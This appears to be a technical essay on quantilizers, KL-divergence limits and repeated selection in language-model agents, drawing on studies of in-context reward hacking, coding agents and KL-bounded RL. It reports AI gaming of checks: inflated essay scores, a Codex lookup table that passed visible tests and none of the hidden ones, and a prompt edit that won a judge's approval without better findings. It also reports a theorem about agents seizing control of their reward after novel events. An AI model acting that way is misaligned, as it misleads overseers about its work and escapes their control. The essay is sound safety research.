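### Slipping into a worse context

A long task can also go wrong through a single lasting change to the context. A coding agent might write in its notes that meeting the deadline matters more than the safety checks. Suppose an ordinary context has a 0.1% chance of shifting at each step, and that any shift is permanent. Over 50 steps of plain sampling, the chance that the context shifts is 1 − 0.999^50, or 4.9%.

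If notes of this kind score well, a 0.1-quantilizer can write one up to 1% of the time at each step. The chance of a shift within 50 steps then rises from 4.9% to as much as 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%. With q = 0.01, it could reach 99.5%. The increase for q = 0.1 is a factor of about eight rather than 10^50 because a single bad choice is enough to cause a shift and no probability can exceed 1.

Once the context has shifted, the per-step bound may no longer exclude anything. Suppose the base does harm in 20% of steps in the shifted context and never in ordinary ones. The bound would then allow a 0.1-quantilizer to do harm with certainty at the next step after the shift. About 4.4% of 50-step runs would include a harmful step without selection, and up to 38.9% would with it. A developer who tested the quantilizer one step at a time in ordinary contexts would see no harm, only an occasional odd note.

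Selection can also prevent the shift. If the score ranks such notes below everything else, the quantilizer never writes one. If the score is unrelated to them, they appear 0.1% of the time, as before. Because a model's own mistakes make further mistakes more likely, selecting against early mistakes should also make later steps more reliable. The developer therefore needs to know both how often the model writes passages that shift the context and what scores those passages receive.

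### What a model infers from selected text

Selection also changes which latent author the model continues as. The changes in each author's weight, which cancel on average under plain sampling, stop cancelling when some outputs are more likely to survive than others. Let T_a be the share of author a's own outputs that fall in the top fraction q. Replacing P(y | x) with Q(y | x) in the earlier sum gives, when no output straddles the cutoff,

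Σ Q(y | x) · w(a | x, y) = w(a | x) · T_a / q

After one selected passage, an author whose outputs reach the top fraction five times as often as average has, on average, five times its previous weight, while an author at the average rate keeps the same expected weight. The next round starts from the new weights, so the effect compounds.

For example, suppose an unusual author has a prior weight of 1%, and 50% of this author's passages score above a threshold, compared with 10% of everyone else's. If a passage carries no other evidence about who wrote it, each selected passage multiplies the odds of the unusual author by 5. Three selected passages raise the odds from 1:99 to 125:99, a weight of about 56%.

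The increase is so large because the model treats each selected passage as a typical draft. The rejected drafts aren't in the context, and someone who writes three excellent passages in a row, with no failures, probably is unusual. A reader who knew that each passage was the best of ten drafts by the same author would multiply the odds by only about 1.5 per passage, because an ordinary author's best of ten beats the mark 65% of the time and the unusual author's nearly always does. After three passages, that reader would put the weight on the unusual author at about 3.5%.

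All of these figures were calculated from an idealized mixture, not measured on a language model. Later evidence has less effect on real models, as Bigelow and colleagues found with personas. If three passages counted as only √3, the weight would reach about 14% instead of 56%. The calculation also keeps the mark fixed, whereas a real quantilizer would raise it as the candidates improved. Editors and authors already select what gets published to some extent, so a model may assign polished text a higher probability than the example assumes, though few authors in its training data publish only paragraphs that beat nine alternatives.

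Whether the shift is dangerous depends on who writes the passages that score well. If the score rewards accurate medical advice, the weight may move towards good doctors, and the base's harm rate may fall. This shift could account for much of the benefit of keeping good work in the context. If the unusual author instead does harm 20% of the time and the others do so once in 100,000 times, the base's harm rate rises from about 0.2% to 11% over the three passages, and the limit at q = 0.1 rises from 2% to 112%.

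Selecting among whole runs also limits this effect. An author's weight is never negative, so the theorem applies to it as it does to any cost. A single selection at q = 0.1 can raise an expected weight of 1% to at most 10%, regardless of the text's length.

A commenter under *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggested using the drift on purpose. The designer would keep asking for the work of a pretty good biologist while the model trained on its own outputs, so the standard of that work would slowly rise. The commenter didn't know whether this would be safer than asking for the world's best biologist directly. Jermyn thought it might be, since a gradual path could avoid a sudden jump from human-like authors to a deceptive AI, but he also found it plausible that a continuous path leads from a median human to a very dangerous model. The multi-step bound supports his caution. If each round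 kept the top 5% and the model learned to reproduce that selection exactly, three rounds could make an output up to 8,000 times as likely as it was originally, the same limit as one selection with q = 1/8,000.

### Scores in the context

A score can also influence the next output by appearing in the context. In-context reward hacking occurs when a model with fixed parameters earns better scores from an evaluator without doing better work. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reports an early example with college application essays.

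The experiment started from 23 essays by human applicants. One copy of a model, the judge, gave each essay written feedback and marks from 1 to 10 under a rubric. Another copy, the author, rewrote the essay in response. The two copies repeated this five times. Both were GPT-3.5 in some runs and GPT-4 in others. Each copy's context included either one or three of the previous rounds, which made four settings and 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human annotators then marked each essay under the same rubric, and no annotator saw two essays from the same sequence.

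With GPT-3.5, the judge's marks rose well above the human ones, and the human marks fell in the last round. The judge and the humans clearly agreed only on grammar and punctuation. In one published sample sequence, the author replaced some words with more dramatic ones and added two closing sentences about the lessons of leadership, and the judge raised its mark for depth from 7 to 9.

The gap between the judge's marks and the human ones seems to have arisen only when the judge could see earlier rounds. Pan and colleagues had the same model mark each essay without any record of those rounds, and its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds. When both saw the same history, the gap appeared even with one round each and grew with three. Pan and colleagues suspect that the shared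 history leads both copies of the model to misread the rubric in the same way.

The author model in this experiment wrote one draft per round and always kept it, so there was no selection. This is equivalent to a quantilizer with q = 1. The bound's factor is therefore 1, and all of the movement is in the base distribution, because the feedback changed what the model was likely to write. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 in such a loop would add a factor of 10 per step on top of that movement. Using a judge with no access to the history would be sensible, but the author model would still tailor its drafts to whatever feedback its context contains.

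The essay experiment measured whether the score diverged from the quality of the essays. Pan and colleagues also describe a separate 2024 study, led by Alexander Pan, of effects that the score leaves out. In that study, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more toxic. The added toxicity is closer than the essay result to the cost in the quantilizer theorem, although the readers were simulated.

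These results are old, and GPT-4 already did better than GPT-3.5 in the essay experiment. Its judge's marks still looked inflated, but the human marks rose towards the end instead of falling. Newer experiments on programming suggest that the problem persists in a different form, despite improvements in models.

*COBALT* (2026) examines whether a model will keep a correct program when the feedback on it is false. The model revises its code over several turns in response to test results, but some of the tests are wrong. It can't edit the tests, so it can pass the wrong ones only by breaking working code. Even the latest models in the study often changed their code to fit the incorrect feedback. Adding examples with faulty tests to the training data reduced this behaviour, but a substantial amount remained.

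### Coding agents that build on their best attempt

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of coding agents that score complete programs and then build on them. It gave the agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each covered one feature. A hidden set of tests combined the same features in realistic ways, without adding requirements beyond the specification. The study measured the gap between an agent's pass rates on the two sets over about 2,000 runs.

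They compared three ways of choosing which program the agent works on next:

- Linear always continues from the latest program and returns the last one, so it uses feedback without selecting among programs.
- Autoresearch also works in a single chain but keeps the program with the best visible score so far.
- AIDE keeps a tree of programs and expands the most promising one. The agent sees the path that led to that program and none of the rejected branches, just as the model in the example above never sees the rejected drafts.

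The most extreme failure came from a task to build a C compiler. In one AIDE run, OpenAI's Codex wrote a 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later it wrote a 2,900-line lookup table that recognized the visible test programs and returned their stored outputs. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it over the compiler.

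AIDE and Autoresearch favour the top score outright, so neither is a quantilizer. A quantilizer would delay selecting such a table. If one candidate in 100 were a lookup table and these always ranked first, a 0.1-quantilizer would have a 10% chance of picking one in each round and a 65% chance of picking at least one over ten rounds. Once it picked one, later candidates would be extensions of a lookup table.

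Deliberate cheating of this kind was rare. More often, an agent built features that each passed their own tests but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The gap therefore measures limited ability as well as exploitation, and models with lower scores on a general knowledge test had larger gaps. None of these failures is harmful in itself, but they show how far a good score can diverge from what the designer wanted.

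The comparison of search methods doesn't show that selection consistently makes the problem worse. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points under all three methods. Codex had its best hidden-test results with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch. OpenCode, an open-source agent run with several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE and did better on the hidden tests with the other two methods. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the search method matters less than the model's ability. They work at Weco AI, and three of the four also co-wrote the AIDE paper, so an independent comparison would be useful.

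More rounds didn't reliably close the gap either. The typical gap grew late in the search under both AIDE and Linear, and stayed flatter under Autoresearch. Since Linear never selects among programs, its growth must come from the agent's repeated work against the visible tests. The worst gaps persisted throughout the search and often grew. The 90th-percentile gap was also about 27 percentage points larger for every tenfold increase in code size. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the growing number of ways in which features interact, rather than a factor compounding over steps, and task size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

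With added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others.

### How hard to select, and what to keep

Even for a single choice, stronger selection isn't always better. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a common pattern under best-of-n, in which true quality first rises with n and then falls while the score keeps rising. The paper offers a method for choosing an n below the point where quality starts to fall. Wahi points out that this decline isn't universal. If a judge simply adds a constant to the true quality of every output, it still ranks them correctly, and selection does no damage. An n tuned for one choice may still be too high for a loop. Best-of-16 can make an output up to 16 times as likely as under the base distribution,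 and a sequence of three such choices up to 4,096 times as likely. The contexts in the third round may also differ considerably from those used to tune n.

A selected output affects the most later contexts when it becomes part of a permanent prompt. Many developers now improve an agent's instructions by generating edits, scoring the results and keeping the best edit. Wahi reports one case from a production system where an AI judge checked another model's reasons for its defect findings. One edit raised the share of reasons that the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the precision of the findings didn't change. One round of selection picked the edit, and every later context then contained it. The case comes from Wahi's own earlier report and isn't a controlled experiment.

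Limiting the length of an edit doesn't limit its effect, since one line can change a model's behaviour a great deal. The best-of-n factor applies to the choice among the generator's proposed edits and doesn't limit how much more harmful the model becomes once the chosen edit is in its prompt. Wahi sees one practical advantage in editing prompts rather than parameters, because people can read an edit, compare versions and restore an old one. A reviewer could have noticed that the new instructions mostly taught the model to use words that scored well with the judge, though predicting from the text alone how an edit will affect later outputs is much harder.

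## Unfamiliar contexts where the predictor cannot rule actions out

An unfamiliar context can weaken a quantilizer's guarantee even if it contains nothing that makes harm likely, such as a hostile prompt or a badly chosen earlier output. A predictor with no data on similar situations can't determine what a person would do next, so it gives some probability to actions that the person would never take. An optimizer can then search for those actions. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can happen with an idealized predictor and reports a related effect in a real language model.

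"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" studies reinforcement learning with a limit on KL divergence. A trusted person, the demonstrator, acts for a while, and an imitator learns to predict what the demonstrator would do. A developer then trains an agent to earn reward while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator within a fixed limit. The limit is supposed to stop the agent from doing anything the demonstrator wouldn't do, but it restricts only how far the agent departs from the imitator, and the imitator can differ from the demonstrator.

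### Close to the imitator, far from the person

An agent can be very close to the imitator, and the imitator very close to the demonstrator, while the agent is infinitely far from the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues make this point with biased coins. Say the demonstrator's coin never lands heads. The imitator's coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses, which is about what a cautious observer would estimate after seeing nearly 1,000 tails in a row. The agent's coin lands heads twice in 1,000 tosses. The three divergences are

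KL(demonstrator ‖ imitator) = log(1/0.999) ≈ 0.0010

KL(agent ‖ imitator) = 0.002 · log 2 + 0.998 · log(0.998/0.999) ≈ 0.0004

KL(agent ‖ demonstrator) = ∞

The last is infinite because the formula divides by the demonstrator's probability of heads, which is zero. If heads stands for an act the demonstrator would never commit, the agent commits it twice as often as the imitator predicts, and this change uses very little of the budget.

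Training a predictor on human text with log loss reduces the first of these divergences, but it hardly penalizes the predictor for giving a little probability to something people never do. Ordinary samples will rarely include such an action, but an optimizer may find it quickly if its reward is high.

Limiting the agent's KL divergence from the demonstrator itself would be much safer, because any finite limit rules out everything the demonstrator would never do. Total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes, doesn't have this property. With a limit of 0.01, an agent could take the highest-reward action 1% of the time even if the demonstrator would never take it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even with a perfect imitator. The problem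 here comes from measuring KL divergence against an imitator that is still uncertain, not from KL divergence itself.

### What an ideal predictor can't exclude

Theorem 1 in the paper gives a reason to doubt that a better predictor with more data would close the gap. The theorem uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object and then halts. Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* that a long string of alternating zeros and ones has low complexity because a short program can print it, while most strings have no description much shorter than themselves.

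The ideal predictor in the theorem is Solomonoff induction. It works like the mixture of latent authors, but it mixes over all possible programs instead. A program of length ℓ bits starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more, and Bayes' rule updates the weights as data arrives.

Now let E be an unprecedented event, meaning one that has never occurred in the history so far, and let it be simple enough for a short program to recognize. The proof then goes as follows:

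1. Take any program s in the mixture. Write another program, s′, that behaves exactly like s until E happens and from then on searches for the actions that earn the most reward.
2. Besides s itself, s′ needs a test for E, a description of the reward and a rule for when to stop searching. These make it longer than s by at most Δ bits, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of s.
3. Until E happens, s and s′ make identical predictions. No data from that period can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights doesn't change.
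4. The same holds for every s. When E first happens, the programs that now switch to seeking reward therefore have at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

Writing ξ for the imitator and π for the reward-seeking policy, this gives, for every possible sequence of later actions a,

ξ(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a)

so no sequence is more than 2^Δ times likelier under π than under ξ, and

KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits

where Δ = K(E) + K(U) + K(v · ξ(history)) + d. U is the reward function, v is a target value that can be as close to the maximum as one likes, and d is a constant that depends on the programming language. The bound covers the entire future after E. The agent pays at most Δ bits to switch, whether it then acts for ten steps or ten million.

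KL divergence is in bits when computed with base-2 logarithms and in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The 2024 preprint of the paper divides Δ by log 2. This makes no difference in bits, where log 2 is 1, but in nats the proof supports multiplying by log 2 instead, so the printed bound is true but about twice as loose as necessary. For Δ = 100 bits, the proof gives 69 nats and the printed formula gives 144.

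Cohen and colleagues need an assumption beyond the theorem to show that the reward-seeking policy is harmful. They call it "fairly plausible" that the only way to keep reward near its maximum permanently is to take control of the reward signal and prevent people from interfering. If the reward had no such loophole, the same switch would be harmless.

### More data and new events

Cohen and colleagues say their result holds regardless of the amount of training. They argue that more data matters only because it covers more of the simple events, so the next unprecedented event is more complex. To illustrate, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone last month with the simplest new thing that happened in that person's second month of life.

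The third term of Δ also depends on the data, because it contains the probability that the predictor gave to the whole history, which shrinks as the history grows. But this adds little, because a program can specify a number near 2^(−n) by giving n, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026), a sequel to this line of work, encodes n in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits. If the history contained 10 trillion bits of information, that would be about 54 bits (37 nats), plus a few for precision. This is tiny compared with the history, but already more than the budgets in the experiment below. The theorem therefore proves that the budget needed for switching barely grows even as the data grows enormously, but not that a budget of 10 or 20 nats would fail with a predictor trained on that much data.

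According to a second proposition, the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows over time more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof needs only the step counter, because reaching step T for the first time is always unprecedented and some large values of T have very short descriptions. After 10 trillion steps, for example, the next power of two is 2^44, and specifying the exponent takes about 10 bits. The next power of two is always at most double the current step, although the simplest event yet to occur may be vastly further ahead.

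The agent can wait for an unfamiliar event instead of causing one. KL divergence from the imitator adds up over time, so an agent that copies the imitator exactly uses none of its KL budget and can keep all of it until something new happens.

Ebtekar and Cohen treat novelty as a matter of degree. The stopping complexity of a moment is the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly then. An event's first occurrence is usually the easiest to pick out. To pick out the hundredth, the program must include the number 100, which adds about 12 bits, so an event becomes familiar gradually. They also define a stopping probability for each moment, the chance that a random program halts there, and these probabilities add up to less than 1 over any history. Fewer than 1,000 moments can therefore have a stopping probability above 1 in 1,000, so very novel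 moments are scarce by this measure. That scarcity is much more reassuring for a system that makes one choice at a random time than for an agent that can wait for a very novel moment.

### The teacher that stopped talking

To look for something similar in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent on top of the base version of Mixtral, an open-weight language model, with no fine-tuning. The agent wrote a teacher's side of a conversation and base Mixtral wrote the student's. A small separate model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. Base Mixtral also served as the imitator, and the researchers measured how far the agent diverged from it.

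The researchers gave the agent a budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole episode and designed it so that it couldn't exceed that budget. They ran three experiments with 20 nats and four with 10, then discarded one of the four because its agent hadn't learned to earn nearly as much reward as the others.

The agents learned to say nothing because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral, earning 0.5, and used very few tokens. A long series of empty exchanges therefore earned more in total than a pleasant conversation. For example, if a friendly exchange takes 40 tokens and earns at most 1, while an empty one takes 8, then five empty exchanges fit in the same space and earn 2.5.

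Mixtral gives little probability to a teacher who ignores a student's remark, so the agent's first empty turns used a large part of its budget. After several of them, the transcript showed two people saying nothing to each other, and Mixtral predicted more silence. The agent could then stay silent by following Mixtral's predictions, using almost no more of its budget. With 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing between turns, which used budget only once and made room for more rewards. With 10 nats, it couldn't change the spacing or reliably get empty replies, but it still used nearly all of its budget trying to establish silence.

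This is the effect of self-generated context from the earlier sections, except that the agent has learned to use it. The total divergence stays within the budget because the divergence at each later step is measured from a conditional distribution that the agent's earlier steps have shifted.

GPT-3.5-turbo then judged pairs of transcripts from the different agents and from plain Mixtral:

| Comparison | First judged "better" | First judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
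|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% (±3.6) | 4.0% (±2.2) |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% (±4.1) | 29.0% (±5.1) |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% (±4.3) | 14.3% (±4.0) |

More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler in every comparison. The judge is an old model and the margins of error cover only sampling error, but the gaps are wide and the transcripts strongly support the result.

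The researchers also retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the divergence per token. The share of empty turns stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch, although the lower divergence per token might have been expected to bring behaviour closer to Mixtral's. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence over an episode instead of the average per token. A forum post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, offers a similar intuition from general experience that the penalty keeps individual sentences natural, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking.

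### What the experiment leaves open

Cohen and colleagues say that they did not verify the whole argument. The theorem relies on reward-maximizing policies being simple because a short program can specify reward maximization. Silence was probably the best policy in this game, but saying nothing is simple whether or not it maximizes reward. They also consider Mixtral and their training method too weak to show the predicted failure. In their view, the experiment confirms that an agent can, with only a small KL divergence from an imitator, steer it into a simple pattern that the demonstrators would not have followed.

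Their evidence for the last part is a judgment about the training data. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and they find it implausible that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They may be right, but nobody counted such conversations. Mixtral's training text probably also includes material other than real conversations, and a worksheet with speaker labels and no dialogue filled in would look much like these transcripts. In that case the silence would be an ordinary shift to another latent author, and Mixtral could be predicting its data quite accurately.

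The experiment also did not test novelty, which is central to the theorem, because all the transcripts began from the same opening. A more direct test would measure how many nats it takes to establish the same odd behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar contexts, and whether that number rises as the imitator gets more data.

### Ten nats and the quantilizer

The experiment did not test a quantilizer, so applying its results to one is an inference. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is at most log(1/q). A bound of 10 nats corresponds to q of about 1 in 22,000, and 20 nats to about 1 in 485 million, so q = 0.1 is mild selection by comparison.

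A 0.1-quantilizer is also safer than an agent with the same KL budget of 2.3 nats, because the agent can use its whole budget to make one outcome more likely. Suppose the imitator would produce that outcome once in 22,000 episodes. A quantilizer that selects once among whole episodes would produce it at most once in 2,200 episodes, while the agent could produce it in up to 29% of episodes.

Repeated selection removes much of this advantage, because the same 10 nats can be spread over several steps. Suppose that establishing a bad pattern takes five steps, and that the imitator would take each one 13.5% of the time given the ones before, so the whole sequence has a log-probability of about −10 nats. If each step ranks first, it fills the top tenth, and a 0.1-quantilizer that selects at every step takes all five with certainty. The imitator then continues the pattern without any selection,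 so making q larger from the sixth step onwards would not prevent it. The multi-step bound allows this, since five selections at q = 0.1 can make a sequence up to 100,000 times more likely.

But the score would have to favour the pattern from the beginning. In the Mixtral experiment, an empty reply earned only 0.5, and the advantage of silence came from its total over the episode. A quantilizer that scored each turn by the student's next reply would probably have preferred a kind remark, whereas one that scored turns by their expected effect on the whole episode might have preferred silence.

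The theorem's proof also bounds the density ratio, not just the KL divergence, which connects it more directly to quantilizers. By Taylor's optimality theorem, when the model writes the whole continuation itself, a quantilizer that selects once among complete continuations with q = 2^(−Δ) would score at least as well as the reward-seeking policy. For Δ = 30, q is about one in a billion. A single selection at q = 0.1 can raise a probability at most tenfold, so it could raise the reward-seeking continuations from their guaranteed minimum of one in a billion to at most one in 100 million. However, the base could give these continuations far more probability than the minimum.

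### A price instead of a budget

The usual KL penalty puts a price on divergence instead of a hard budget, by subtracting β times the divergence from the reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy under this penalty is

π(y) = P(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z

where P is the starting model, r is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. They interpret it as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as evidence. If the best and worst rewards differ by R, no output becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is again about 22,000. If the rewards for 30 replies add up, R can reach 30, and the limit becomes e^300, which is vacuous.

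The formula also shows when a tiny prior probability stops offering protection. If a simple policy has one millionth of the prior weight of ordinary behaviour, it becomes more likely than ordinary behaviour once its reward is higher by more than 13.8 · β, or about 1.4 when β = 0.1. This is consistent with what Cohen and colleagues found when they tried a fixed penalty per token. An agent that discovered a strategy with high enough reward ignored the penalty, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything, so they switched to a hard budget.

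Their abstract describes all current cutting-edge language models as agents trained with a KL penalty toward a purely predictive model, which is too sweeping. Lambert, in *Lecture 10* of a course on training models after pretraining, presents the penalty as a standard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but notes "different best practices" for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the answers. The theorem would still apply wherever a developer relies on closeness to a predictor, but developers rely on it to different degrees.

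### From ideal prediction to trained networks

Solomonoff induction cannot be computed, so no trained network carries it out exactly. Cohen and colleagues defend its use as a model of extremely careful reasoning, and argue that if it fails in some way, we should be wary of real systems failing in the same way as they become more careful. Ebtekar and Cohen cite recent work suggesting that deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction well, in particular by preferring simple explanations. *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) concludes more cautiously that networks seem to fit the comparison in some respects, but that computational limits complicate it. Chedid also cautions that learning guarantees proved for Bayesian averaging under particular assumptions do not automatically transfer to general Transformer language models.

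I think the computational limits matter most. The proof uses programs that search for the best possible actions, and the ideal predictor has the results of that search without having to compute them. A network does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It can give probability to silence or endless repetition, which are easy to compute, but it can't give much extra probability to a brilliant plan for seizing control of its reward unless it can work out some of that plan. For today's models, the experiment therefore shows the more realistic version of the result, in which optimization finds a crude pattern that the model readily continues. The full version becomes more plausible as predictors get better at modelling a skilled planner.

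Networks could also do worse than the theorem suggests. An ideal predictor gives strange actions some probability because it has weighed the alternatives, and 2^(−Δ) may be very small. A network in an unfamiliar context may simply be wrong, with no guarantee that its errors are small. The near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests are probably an example. In the LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader compares the Mixtral result with adversarial images, in which a tiny change makes a classifier fail. The reader suggests measuring normality at several scales, so that both each token and a summary of the conversation have to look ordinary. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student throughout" would stand out, though the reader adds that whether a model gives it a low probability would need to be tested.

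Another reader there objects that staying close to human behaviour works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. A third thinks that people can judge results in new situations better than they can predict behaviour, and would, for example, gladly reward a cure for malaria even if they would not have taken the steps towards it themselves. Cohen and colleagues partly agree, acknowledging that any limit meant to prevent radically inhuman behaviour may also hold back superhuman ability. Their proposed remedy, an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, has the same drawback, and so does a quantilizer.

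## Estimating how harmful the base distribution is in a given context

A quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected cost to 1/q times that of the base distribution, so a developer who wants a numerical bound must estimate the base's expected cost in the given context. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, this is the base's harm rate, and the obvious way to measure it is to sample from the model many times in that context and count how often the harm occurs.

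### The price of direct sampling

If the harm rate is p, the chance that n independent draws are all harmless is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn = log 20, which is about 3, so

95% upper limit on p after n clean draws ≈ 3/n

Suppose a developer wants to promise that a 0.1-quantilizer does harm at most once in 10,000 choices. The base distribution's rate of harm must then be at most one in 100,000. Showing this takes 300,000 draws in that one context, none of them harmful. If one draw is harmful, the total needed rises to about 474,000.

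Published evaluations are usually much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs, and points out that a count of zero does not give the failure rate. The upper limit on the rate after 2,800 clean runs is 0.11%, so a 0.1-quantilizer could fail up to 1.1% of the time and a 0.01-quantilizer up to 11%.

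A single harmless answer is even weaker evidence that a model won't produce harmful ones. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when the researchers drew 10,000 answers per request, they found at least one harmful answer for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

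The developer could also skip the theorem and test the quantilizer's own outputs. Showing that at most 1 in 10,000 is harmful takes 30,000 outputs with no harmful ones among them. Only a tenth of base draws reach the top tenth, so producing those outputs again takes about 300,000 base draws. Both methods take about the same number of base draws for any harm limit L and selected fraction q, because the theorem requires 3/(qL) base draws, and a direct test requires 3/L selected outputs at about 1/q draws each.

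For a fixed score and q, I think the direct test is better. It requires checking only 30,000 outputs for harm instead of 300,000, and it can pass even if the base distribution produces harmful outputs that score badly. Measuring the base distribution is worthwhile when the developer expects to change the score, because one measurement covers every score and every q.

### Contexts that occur only once

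Drawing 300,000 samples is practical for a fixed prompt that opens millions of conversations. In a long task, however, every context is new. A developer can save each context and sample from it again, but a 50-step run contains 50 contexts and would need 15 million draws, and the next run contains 50 different ones. If the agent uses tools, the developer also has to restore the files and databases as they stood at each step. In practice, the developer has to base the estimate on other contexts.

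OpenAI has measured how well a model's misbehaviour in ordinary chat can be predicted before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated grader flags misbehaviour in these replies, and after release the researchers compare the predicted rates with the real ones. For GPT-5.4, they forecast rates for 20 categories of misbehaviour.

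Most forecasts for the releases studied fell within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst, for a form of cheating called calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21 (a forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies against a real rate of 35.2). Most of the large errors came from differences between the test environment and the real one. Using conversations from the older model contributed much less, and alone would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5. That is encouraging, since the older model wrote part of each of those contexts.

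The forecasts are averages over many conversations, though, and a single context can be very different from the average. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. These are some of the estimated harm rates for one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes:

| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
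|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

Rewording the request with almost the same meaning raises the limit for Phi-4 at q = 0.1 from about one in 110,000 to 190%, which is vacuous because it is above 100%. The table shows the worst rewordings, and typical ones change the rate less. But a developer who measured the rate for the original request and assumed that a paraphrase would be about as safe could be wrong by a factor of 200,000.

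So an average can carry over well even when the estimate for an individual context is useless. Selection also makes estimation harder, because no quantilizer chose the replies in the conversations from OpenAI's study. A developer who plans to quantilize every step should collect test contexts from runs where every step was already quantilized.

### Making the harm common and correcting for it

To reduce the number of draws in a fixed context, one can sample from a model that does the harm more often and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. If U is the distribution of the less safe model, and h(y) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate from k samples y₁ to y_k is

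P(harm | x) ≈ (1/k) · Σ h(y_i) · P(y_i | x) / U(y_i | x)

Suppose the original model produces a harmful output once in 100,000 samples and the unsafe model U does so 10% of the time, with every harmful output 10,000 times more likely under U. Of 1,000 samples from U, about 100 are harmful. Each gets a weight of 1/10,000, so the weights sum to about 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

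Angell and colleagues make the unsafe model by steering the original one. They average its internal activations separately over 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction from the activations makes the model refuse less. To keep the weights from varying too much, they can mix in the original model's predictions, or steer only the first few tokens and let the original model finish. They choose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

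Their estimates used 500 to 1,000 samples per request and mostly agreed with direct counts from 10,000 samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. If the same reduction held at lower rates, the developer would need 15,000 to 30,000 draws instead of 300,000. But a count from 10,000 draws can't verify an estimated rate of one in 100,000, so the reduction is unconfirmed at rates that low. They also used a fallible language model to judge harm, and they tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

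For a quantilizer, I would worry most about harms that the steered model rarely produces. Steering a model to stop refusing probably makes open compliance common, but the harmful outputs that a score favours may look like good work. Suppose an act of subtle sabotage has a probability of one in 10,000 under the original model and one in a million under the steered one. A thousand samples from the steered model will miss it 99.9% of the time, making the estimate too low. Otherwise, a single sample of it will add 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, but the developer runs the test once. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which also uses importance sampling on language models' outputs, identifies the difficulty as making a broad range of rare outcomes more likely by similar factors.

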